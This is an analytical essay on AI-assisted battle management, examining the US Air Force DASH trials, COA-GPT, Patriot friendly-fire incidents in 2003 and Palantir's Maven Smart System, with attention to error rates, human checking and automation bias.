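The US Air Force has since divided this work into smaller steps and tested software for some of them in trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The trials follow a 2022 scheme called the Transformational Model for Decision Advantage. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* describes the scheme, which breaks command and control into 52 decisions. Thirteen of them belong to battle management, the job of directing aircraft and other forces during an operation. Each of the three trials in 2025 addressed one decision.

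The first decision is called "perceive actionable entity". *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes it as determining which actions are possible, permissible and desirable. The entity may be hostile, friendly, neutral or unidentified, and the action may be a strike, a rescue or a delivery of supplies. These criteria roughly match parts of the assignment problem. Whether an action is possible depends on which assets can reach the entity in time, the constraints determine whether it is permissible, and the objective ranks how desirable it is.

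Suppose an unidentified ship approaches a port. A force could strike it, jam its radar, photograph it or leave it alone. Jamming is not possible if no aircraft with a jammer is close enough, and a strike is not permissible if the rules of engagement forbid strikes on unidentified ships. If both apply, two options remain, and photographing the ship will probably rank first. An officer who knows the rules can cross out a strike that the software wrongly leaves on the list. But if the software wrongly removes jamming because of an old position report, the officer may never learn that it was possible.

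The Air Force calls the results Battle Effects. Henley describes them as recommendations limited by constraints such as rules of engagement and time sensitivity. They are therefore close to execution options, although the developers could choose the format and how the software presented its information.

The next decision, "match effectors", is the closest to weapon-target assignment. An effector is a weapon or other means of producing an effect, such as a jammer. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, defines the step as one in which the software takes a list of possible effects and ranks the assets, or sets of assets, best suited to each. One target may require a set, such as a weapon on one aircraft, a second weapon on another, a surveillance aircraft and a data link.

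The software then generates courses of action by adding to each ranked match the support needed while the plan is carried out, such as refuelling or the suppression of air defences. A bomber may be able to approach from several directions, each with its own risks and support needs, so the number of options grows quickly. Four possible effects, with five sets of assets for each effect and six routes for each set, make 120 options for a single target.

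### DASH-1: faster decisions, more solutions

The first trial ran for two weeks in Las Vegas in April 2025. Four companies and a team of Air Force programmers worked with American and Canadian battle managers to build tools for the first decision. The battle managers ran one simulated scenario with their usual equipment as a baseline, then a similar but not identical scenario with the new tools.

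Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the series, gave the results of an initial analysis. Average decision time fell seven-fold, and the software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people did without it and produced three times as many valid solutions. He described the software's errors as "on par with human error".

The order of the runs weakens the comparison. The battle managers had already practised on one scenario when they received the tools, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The second scenario may also have been easier. Practice alone is unlikely to make anyone seven times faster, but a group that ran both scenarios without the tools would have shown how much practice contributed.

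At the same error rate, software that proposes more solutions also produces more wrong ones. If people propose 20 solutions and 2 are wrong, software that proposes 60 at that rate gets 6 wrong. The number of valid solutions triples from 18 to 54, but the reviewer has four more bad proposals to find.

### DASH-2: thousands of matches and some bad ones

Six companies and the Air Force team took part in the second trial, in July 2025, which covered matching effectors to targets. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports from the site that when an order to deal with a target arrived, the software produced a ranked list of available assets, often with reasons for the ranking. Developers sat beside the battle managers during 45-minute simulations and changed their code in response to what they heard.

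Officials have given figures for the gain in speed that are hard to reconcile. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, who represents his service on the team behind the series, said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) divides the time by the number of plans to get a 400-fold difference. The difference in waiting time alone is 120-fold. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times faster. He may have been measuring a different part of the process or averaging over all the tools. It is unclear which figure indicates how much sooner an order could go out.

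Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 for each problem. A count like this can overstate how many real choices an officer has. If software lists ten aircraft with thirty take-off times each, it has produced 300 options, but the officer may see only ten real choices.

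Henley also reports that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance. General Claude was more cautious when he spoke to reporters in September 2025, a few days after the Air Force published her article. He said the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. In his example, the software had matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without considering that the sky was cloudy.

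The two accounts can both be true, because a tool that is as accurate as people can still produce many bad plans. The general's example shows the kind of mistake a reviewer has to look for. The weapon exists, is in range, and may be an excellent choice on a clear day. Suppose this infrared weapon succeeds with probability 0.8 in clear weather and 0.2 in cloud, while a radar-guided weapon succeeds with probability 0.6 in either. (These figures are invented, like those in the other small examples.) For a target worth 10, software that ignores the weather calculates an expected remaining value of 2 with the infrared weapon and 4 with the radar-guided one, so it ranks the infrared weapon first. In cloud, the expected remaining value with the infrared weapon is actually 8. The ranking doesn't show the mistake, so an officer would have to know both the weapon and the weather to find it.

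When software omits a factor, it makes the same mistake in every option that depends on that factor. Ohlund said that a single fix to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent. If the company's list had contained 6,000 recommendations, about 1,800 would have been invalid, and the fix would have corrected more than 1,200 of them. Ohlund's "would have" implies that nobody had yet shown the improvement in a new run.

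General Claude attributed such omissions to the two-week development period, which left too little time for checks and balances, and said that real development would take longer. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools also sometimes produced inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message, and suggested that the Air Force could organise its data better.

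### DASH-3: the best tool against tired people

The third trial began in September 2025 and required complete courses of action. British officers joined the Americans and Canadians, and six companies and an Air Force team again took part. The problems included an airstrike, a damaged air base whose aircraft had to land elsewhere, a strange electromagnetic signal, and a disabled Navy vessel adrift.

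Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports the most favourable result of the series. People typically took about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's options met the same standard. Ohlund described the machines' recommendations as up to 90 percent faster, although a drop from 19 minutes to under one is a reduction of about 95 percent.

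He gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put participants under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. Most participants had experience in air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified approximations of the real figures, so even experienced people could not rely on what they knew.

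Both sides received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including spreadsheets with the probability that each weapon would defeat a given target. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered some of this. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The 97 percent result therefore relied on considerable human preparation, which the time of less than a minute does not include. In a real operation, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed.

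The trial did not properly reproduce the conditions in which General Claude had seen errors. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced it by hand, a practice called white carding. Henley gives closed airfields and delays as examples. A tool can pass such a test by choosing another airfield and still send an infrared weapon into cloud. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, then commander of the squadron that hosted the trials, calls weather a key focus of DASH-3, but Ohlund told Henley that it was not a primary focus.

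Ohlund also said that his team had observed no hallucinations, meaning outputs in which an AI system presents incorrect or irrelevant material. But someone checking for invented aircraft or nonsensical orders could easily miss the error with the infrared weapon. He said that none of the companies' six tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is only one of the thirteen steps in battle management.

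### What the percentages measure

The 97 and 48 percent figures are hard to interpret because Henley's articles leave out who judged the plans, what made a plan valid, and how many plans each percentage is based on. It also matters whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. If they checked the plans against the briefing documents, the 97 percent figure mainly shows how well the tool applied those documents, and a plan based on a wrong probability in a spreadsheet would still pass. Nearly all the numbers also come from officials who run the series or from Henley, who writes for an Air Force public affairs office.

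A valid plan may still be poor. Sending all three interceptors at the lesser of two threats breaks no constraint, but in the running example it leaves 10.75 instead of 4.6. None of the three trials has a published figure for how close the machines' plans came to the best available. An optimality gap would provide that figure if the problem were written as a formula.

The comparison is uneven too, because it compares the best of seven tools with people in general. Suppose each of seven tools produces valid plans 85 percent of the time and is tested on 30 plans. The best score will average about 93 percent through luck alone, which is the optimiser's curse applied to tools instead of targets. Luck of this size can't explain the difference between 97 and 48 percent, but it could explain a good part of the difference between the winner and the other tools. The Air Force can buy the best tool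 and ignore the rest, but it should first test that tool again on new problems.

The human figure is also uncertain because the samples are small. If it came from 12 valid plans out of 25, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 67 percent. The uncertainty would be greater if a few crews had made all the plans, because one confused crew could account for many of the failures.

DASH-3 compared plans made by machines with plans made by people. The most useful number would be the share of bad plans among those that people approve after using the tools, which this comparison does not measure. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The officers then had to spend time completing them. To measure how well officers and tools work together, the organisers could put known bad plans into the lists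 and count how many the officers reject.

### The time it takes to check

At DASH-2's rate of 6,000 solutions an hour, one officer would have 0.6 seconds to check each solution. At a minute each, checking 6,000 would take 100 hours. In practice, the officer would read only the first few entries on the list, so the ranking would determine which plans a person examines.

The top of a ranked list can contain a higher share of invalid options than the rest. If 90 out of 300 options are invalid and validity is unrelated to rank, the first ten will contain three invalid options on average. But in the cloud example, the infrared weapon ranks first because of the error. If several aircraft carry that weapon, options that use it could fill all ten places.

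Even without this effect, a short list takes some work. The table assumes that errors are independent, that the officer goes down the list until a plan passes, and that a check catches 60 percent of invalid plans and never rejects a valid one. All figures are illustrative.

| Share of plans that are valid | Invalid plans in a list of ten, on average | Chance that the list contains at least one | Chance that the approved plan is invalid |
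|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 97% | 15% |
| 90% | 1 | 65% | 4% |
| 97% | 0.3 | 26% | 1% |

If each check takes two minutes, checking all ten plans takes 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes people in DASH-2 took to produce three plans themselves. An officer who stops at the first plan that passes needs only two or three minutes on average, but misses the comparison between options that is the main reason for offering several.

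An officer who rarely sees a bad plan may also check less carefully. If the officer catches only 20 percent of invalid plans instead of 60, the chance of approving one in the last row rises from 1.2 to 2.4 percent. That is still lower than the 4 percent for a careful officer with a less accurate tool. But the chance would be 3 percent without a check, so the officer's approval now removes very little of the risk.

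The options a person would not have thought of are the hardest to check. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he thinks first of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the same job without putting anyone in danger. He saw this as a reason to have such software, which can surely widen the choice. He also said that he lacks the training to make full use of the other services' systems. A battle manager in his position can recognise that using a satellite is a good idea but may not notice that it will be out of view when it is needed.

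Ohlund expects people to become less involved in the planning. In his terms, a human "in the loop" helps create the decision, while a human "on the loop" receives recommendations that the computer has sorted, prioritised and sequenced, and then makes the final decisions. The human on the loop has more time for each decision but has seen less of how the options came about.

### Language models as planners

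The Army is testing an approach that relies more openly on a language model. *COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) describes a system that includes excerpts from military doctrine and other expert knowledge in a large language model's input, a method called in-context learning that requires no retraining. The commander adds mission details in words and images, receives draft courses of action within seconds, and asks for changes. Goecks compared the system with a human expert and with reinforcement learning algorithms in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II.

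A game of this kind quickly shows whether a plan wins, but it is a weak test of whether the plan is permissible. Putting doctrine in a prompt also doesn't rule out plans that violate it, as a constraint in a solver would. A language model can repeat a rule accurately and still propose a plan that breaks it, so a separate program or a person has to check the plan.

The Army took COA-GPT to Project Convergence Capstone 6, its largest experiment, at Fort Irwin in California from 17 to 29 July 2026. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes it as an experimental testbed with an interface that lets leaders show their intentions by drawing on a shared map. Drawing may reduce one source of error, since a line on a map is less ambiguous than a description of it. The Army published the article during the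 exercise, and it contains no results on plan quality.

Replacing one language model with another can change the expected harm without changing any written limit. In the simulated conflicts of *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, while Gemini-2.5 selected 0.90. The average casualty value that LLaMA-3.1 accepted was 28.4, compared with 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Newer models may behave differently.

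### The 2026 trials: several tools in a row

In May 2026, the Air Force connected tools for all three decisions in an experiment called MASH (the M stands for "Multi"). Each run used three tools built by different teams, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and that it could now complete five or six. Ohlund, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, said that the analysis was still going on and that early trends resembled the previous successes, but he gave no figures for validity.

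Those figures will matter because errors accumulate along a chain of tools. If each of three tools is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 percent of the time. At 97 percent each, all three are right 91 percent of the time. The later tools may also make an early error harder to see. If the first tool misidentifies a fishing boat as a warship, the second can select a suitable weapon and the third can plan the refuelling correctly, and the plan will look sound to anyone who checks only the weapon and the refuelling.

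The Air Force held another DASH trial in July 2026. Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) describes the task as building modular tools that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action. Software assessed the baseline runs and the runs with the companies' tools as they happened, so everyone could see the effect immediately. The organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario, which is a better test than keeping them fixed, because software that applies the old rules for even a minute can offer plans that have just been forbidden. The article gives no performance figures, so it is not yet possible to say how well the tools kept up.

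### What an option should contain

The errors in these trials suggest what an officer would need to see. In the example with the clouds, the software could present its first choice as follows.

| Part of the option | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Aircraft 1 strikes the depot with an infrared-guided weapon at 14:20 |
| Estimated chance of success | 0.8 in clear weather, 0.2 in cloud |
| Assumptions | Clear sky, from a forecast made at 11:00; a drone identified the depot at 13:50 |
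| Binding constraint | Expected harm of 4.9, with a cap of 5 |
| Best rejected alternative | Aircraft 2 with a radar-guided weapon, chance of success 0.6 in any weather |
| Would change the ranking | A chance of clear sky below two thirds |
| Valid until | 14:30, or any change in the rules of engagement |

The officer can see from the assumptions what to verify. A forecast from 11:00 is more than three hours old by the time of the strike, and anyone can check the current weather by looking outside or calling a weather officer. The option should also show where its probabilities come from. The binding constraint shows that the estimate of harm is the next thing to check.

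An estimate of uncertainty is most useful when the officer can act on it. If the chance of clear sky is one half, the infrared weapon succeeds with probability 0.5 on average. An officer who saw only that average would not know that the probability is 0.8 if the sky is clear and 0.2 if it isn't, and that looking at the sky would settle which applies. The infrared weapon matches the other weapon's 0.6 when the chance of clear sky is two thirds, because 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. With that threshold on the screen, the officer only needs to judge whether the chance of clear sky is clearly above two thirds and doesn't have to estimate it precisely.

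Showing rejected alternatives lets the officer see what the software considered. The best rejected alternative is worth showing, even if it scores a little lower, along with the options to wait and to do nothing. Because of the optimiser's curse, the software should also show how many alternatives it examined. If a constraint ruled out a plan that looked better, naming the constraint gives the officer a chance to notice that someone entered it wrongly. In the example of the unidentified ship, the software could explain why it ruled out jamming with the line "Jamming: no aircraft in range, position report two hours old", which the officer could then challenge.

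The record should also include the name and version of each tool. In MASH, operators saw the same interface whichever company's software was running behind it. Henley presents this as an advantage, and it does make the tools easier to use. But if one tool turns out to ignore cloud cover, the staff must be able to find every option it influenced.

These entries are still needed when a system explains its options in sentences. DefenseScoop reports that the explanations in DASH-2 gave battle managers more confidence, which helps only if the explanations are true. The language model that Autenrieb and Ostermann tested explained a reassignment that was not in its own list. An officer can check "assumes clear sky" against the weather but has no way to check "best overall match for the commander's intent."

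All this information takes time to read, so the software would have to show fewer options or group them. If 200 of 300 options assume clear sky, the officer can check that assumption once and keep or discard all 200. A separate program can test each option against the written rules in a fraction of a second, which leaves people free to look for what the rules omit. A different team should write this program, since programmers who forgot about clouds in the planner might forget about them in the checker too.

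The information also has to accompany the option. Ohlund points out that an air battle manager has no authority to order an action in space or cyberspace and instead prepares a menu of options for a commander who has that authority. The commander may not have followed the situation from the start, and may receive the menu after the battle manager has removed options that looked doubtful. If the menu shows only a ranking, the commander can't tell whether anyone has checked the weather.

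## The Patriot air-defence system in 2003: a human veto under time pressure

The officers in the DASH trials chose among simulated plans and could spend minutes on each choice. Crews of the Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, fired real interceptors and had about a minute at most to decide when a missile seemed to be coming at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably stopped them all. They also shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

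### Two modes and the settings behind them

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, a van where the crew watches the radar's tracks on screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes how a track leads to a launch in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The radar detects an object, and the software classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The crew adds what it knows from other sources and applies the rules of engagement. If the engagement goes ahead, the system assigns an interceptor to the track. Hawley mentions one launch by "the first available launcher", so the choice of launcher may sometimes be very simple.

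In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. The choice of mode matters most when the crew runs out of time to decide whether a track is hostile, because the system then holds fire in semi-automatic mode and may let a missile through, whereas in automatic mode it fires, possibly at a friendly aircraft.

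Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft of all kinds, where it is much more likely to misclassify a target. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that units should not use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to manage each step, so crews used the mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. The Army came to rely on it because it appeared to have worked, though critics have disputed that.

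Because crews have so little time at the console, people exercise much of their control through settings fixed beforehand. Classification criteria determine which flight paths count as which threats. Rules of engagement state which threats a crew may fire at on its own authority. Commanders also choose the mode and whether launchers are ready or on standby. In the assignment problem, the criteria determine the target list, and the other settings constrain what the system may do about those targets. People have time to think when they choose these settings, but they have to guess which situations will arise.

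### The Tornado, 23 March

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two RAF Tornado bombers were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, gives the date as 22 March because it was still the 22nd in London.

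The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signals, coming straight at the battery. The crew checked the track with IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that equipment on an aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. The rules allowed the crew to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and it did.

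The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. US Central Command separately reported that the crew had less than a minute and was monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different intervals, such as the time since the track appeared and the time since it met all the criteria for engagement. Even a minute is little time to work out that the symbol on the screen is wrong.

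Several safeguards had failed before that minute began. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the cockpit may not have displayed it. A reply in the encrypted mode, Mode 4, would have prevented both the classification and the launch. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment. The codes would have helped only if Mode 1 still worked on the Tornado despite the fault. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The inquiry thought a better picture would probably have let the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

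The classification criteria were also much too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles available anywhere in the world, and a bomber descending towards its base met them. The inquiry concluded that they should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

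The software treated the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. The crew then checked for a reply and found none. If the crew took this as confirmation, it counted the same evidence twice.

The inquiry found that the crew had followed its rules of engagement, and that the rules did not adequately protect friendly aircraft. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame.

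### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 25 March, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference between radars. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, explains that Patriot radars placed close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft.

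The tactical director at the battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriot missiles brought down an F/A-18 returning to the aircraft carrier USS *Kitty Hawk* and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

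The crew saw a ballistic missile on their screen, and Hawley doubts that they knew they had engaged an aircraft. The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the expected position of its target. There was no missile there, and the seeker locked on to the F/A-18. According to Hawley's 2007 report, however, the system misclassified the aircraft as a missile. The remedy depends on which account is correct. Tighter criteria may stop software from mistaking an aircraft for a missile, but exposing a ghost track, which has no real object behind it, may take another sensor that covers the same patch of sky and detects nothing.

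The order to ready the launchers was in effect the order to fire, so it left no time to object before the launch. The crew could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board decided that there was enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thinks that judgment was hindsight. The missing safeguard was a step requiring someone to approve firing at this particular track. Standby prevented all launches, and returning the launchers to ready let the system fire at any track it was prepared to engage.

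### A correct answer to the wrong problem

The system's choice to engage was sound in both cases given its inputs, as was the solver's recommendation to fire at the misidentified airliner. The errors had occurred earlier, in the inputs that listed the Tornado and the ghost track as missiles.

The ghost track shows that the basic model also has no term for the chance that an interceptor will hit something other than its assigned target.

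A designer can add the possibility that a track is friendly. Let q be the probability that it is a missile, V the loss the missile would cause, and C the loss from shooting down a friend. If the interceptor is equally likely to hit either, firing is worthwhile only when q × V is greater than (1 − q) × C. This means q must be above one half if the two losses are equal, and above three quarters if shooting down a friend counts as three times as bad. The rule ignores the option of waiting for more information, which would probably have saved the Tornado. It also requires a realistic value for q, which depends heavily on how many friendly aircraft are flying.

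The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. The next table shows how such a ratio affects the results of a very accurate classifier, assuming that the system recognises all nine missiles and has the error rates given.

| Friendly sorties misclassified as missiles | False alarms | Share of all alarms that are false |
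|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |

Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among eleven engagements by US units, or 18 percent. Those two losses amount to only about one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties, but many sorties never came near a Patriot, and the rate was higher for those that did. *Machine Failing* gives three incidents in twelve engagements, or 25 percent, because it includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot battery was the target. A crew that has seen the software classify thousands of flights correctly has good reason to trust it, yet a launch recommendation can still be wrong almost one time in five.

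The Defense Science Board's task force identified three main shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Air-defence systems did not share data well, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". Patriot's way of operating was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, which made it a poor match for this war. The task force recommended more operator control and safe corridors for returning aircraft. It still judged the missile defence a substantial success and noted that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

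### Crews trained to trust the system

In 2004 Hawley's laboratory began studying the incidents at the request of Major General Michael Vane, the Army's air-defence chief. Vane described the crews' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He also worried about the crews' absolute trust in the automation.

Hawley traces that trust to the Army, whose Patriot units taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. Earlier tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but this finding did not reach the training courses. Crews practised fixed drills, with little work on ambiguous situations, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley calls the result automation bias, or unwarranted reliance on the machine. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in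 practice fully automatic. Official policy required "positive human control", but in his experience this could mean little more than having somebody sit at the console.

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had a reason to see the incidents as confirmation. But later evidence supports him. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software that it had designed partly to correct the problems of 2003. In those tests, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent.

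*Machine Failing* places more of the blame on how the Army and Raytheon, the main contractor, developed the system. They left most user feedback until the design was nearly finished, when changes were expensive. According to the article, more experienced crews would probably have made little difference, because they would have had the same short time and the same poor information. Hawley makes a similar criticism, and much of the article's evidence comes from him, so the two accounts are not independent. They differ mainly over how much training could achieve. The British finding about delay gives some support to the case for training, since a crew that had practised with false alarms might have waited. But if the missile had been real, it could have destroyed the radar and perhaps killed the crew while they waited.

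### The case for automatic fire

Hawley accepts that some attacks require automatic operation. In a saturation attack, so many missiles arrive together that people cannot keep up. If twenty arrive at once and the crew has a minute to launch but needs ten seconds to check each track, it can approve only six launches, and fourteen missiles get through unopposed. A crew that trusts the system too little can therefore also cause deaths. Even one missed missile can kill many people. In 1991, an Iraqi Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a timing error in Patriot's software, not a slow crew, kept the system from intercepting it.

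After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley argues that this took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can get permission. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot defended, so the restriction was never tested, and the absence of further friendly fire under it does not show that it was safe.

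A commander could require consent while missiles are few and switch to automatic mode for a mass attack. This would have suited the 2003 war, when nine missiles came in thirty days. But the first salvo may arrive before anyone has switched, and everyone in the chain of command must know which mode is in force. The tactical director's order on 2 April went wrong because not everyone did.

### What changed afterwards

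The most direct change to the controls was a setting called Weapon Safe. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes it as a step back from fully automated engagement. The setting has the protective effect of putting the launchers on standby but requires explicit consent to each engagement.

| Setting | What leads to a launch |
|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | An operator authorises the engagement |
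| Automatic, launchers ready | Nobody stops the engagement in time |
| Automatic, launchers on standby | Someone returns a launcher to ready |
| Weapon Safe | An operator consents to engaging that track |

Weapon Safe would probably have prevented the launch on 2 April, because the order to bring launchers to ready would no longer have been enough to cause one. It might not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down believed they were firing at a missile, and a crew with that belief can press a consent button as a routine step.

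The Army also added oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training times had not increased substantially and that the Army still moved people on before they became fully proficient. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* describes a desktop course for less experienced crews to practise the reasoning that experts use. The RAF's commander recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check with a control authority after each take-off.

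According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, later Patriot software improves combat identification and adds Mode 5, a newer form of IFF. DOT&E has also repeatedly urged the Army to test Patriot in joint exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, sensors and weapons. Tests with only a few targets cannot show how often the system misclassifies friendly aircraft in crowded airspace.

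### Scarce interceptors and faster software

By 2026, a shortage of interceptors had given commanders another reason to check a track before firing. Military Times reports that operators must decide quickly when and where to use the few they have. Manufacturers are raising output, but The Washington Times (2026) notes that many production lines were small before the recent wars. The European company MBDA needed 30 months to make an Aster interceptor in 2025, down from 42 months in 2022. An interceptor fired at a ghost track is therefore unavailable for the next wave of attacks and may take years to replace.

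A shortage of interceptors protects friendly aircraft only by accident. Suppose a doubtful track has a 30 percent chance of being a missile, stopping that missile is worth 10, and an interceptor would stop it with probability 0.8. Firing then gains 2.4 on average. A solver that values each interceptor at 2.5 will not assign one to the track. If new deliveries lower that value to 1, it will, even though the chance that the track is an airliner or a returning bomber has not changed.

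The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies for AI software that would combine radar, satellite and other data into one picture of space and missile threats, with proposals due on 24 September 2026. The request addresses one of the problems of 2003, since data from more sources might have identified the Tornado or exposed the ghost track. The software must display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. A five-second delay is worth accepting for better information if a crew has a minute, but it would take up half of the ten seconds in Hawley's figure for the Tornado.

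The Defense Innovation Unit also wants alerts with confidence scores, which could feed a person's decision or an automated process. If such alerts guided launches, someone would have to decide beforehand how high a score justifies firing. A score tuned in an exercise with ten friendly aircraft for each missile would greatly overstate the chance that a target was a missile in a war with 4,000 friendly aircraft for each one.

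## The Maven Smart System: ranked options in a war

In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, American staffs were ordered to carry out an overwhelming air assault and had thousands of possible targets, many of them fixed sites, whereas a Patriot crew in 2003 had one track to judge and at most a minute to do it. The staffs used the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that puts intelligence from many sources on one map, marks possible targets and proposes ways to attack them.

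The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to have software search drone video that nobody had time to watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the system now has roughly 80,000 users. The estimate is extrapolated from a reported 20,000 users in May 2025 and Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

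### From a yellow box to an order

In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated the Maven Smart System. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* quotes his commentary, and CSIS describes what a user sees at each step.

Suppose a satellite image shows a missile launcher. Software trained to recognise objects in pictures, called a computer-vision model, draws a yellow box around it. A user accepts the box with a few clicks, which turns it into a detection, and moves the detection into a workflow that leads towards a strike. The software then ranks aircraft or other assets that could attack the launcher, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* calls this part the AI Asset Tasking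 Recommender and mentions the most suitable munition as another factor. The user picks an asset, orders the strike and watches the result in the same interface. Stanley said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving each detection from one to the next by hand.

A ranked asset listed with its time, fuel and munition is effectively an execution option. People make decisions at three points, when they accept the box, choose the asset and order the strike. Whether the target is correctly identified depends mostly on the first decision. By the time the assets appear, the object is already labeled a launcher in the workflow, and the figures for time, distance and fuel are the same whether or not that label is right.

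A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the video was an "extended Palantir commercial" and did not cover everything the system does. The official thought it gave viewers the false impression that AI was running the war. A demonstration also moves at the presenter's pace, so it can't show how carefully people check a box when hundreds more are waiting.

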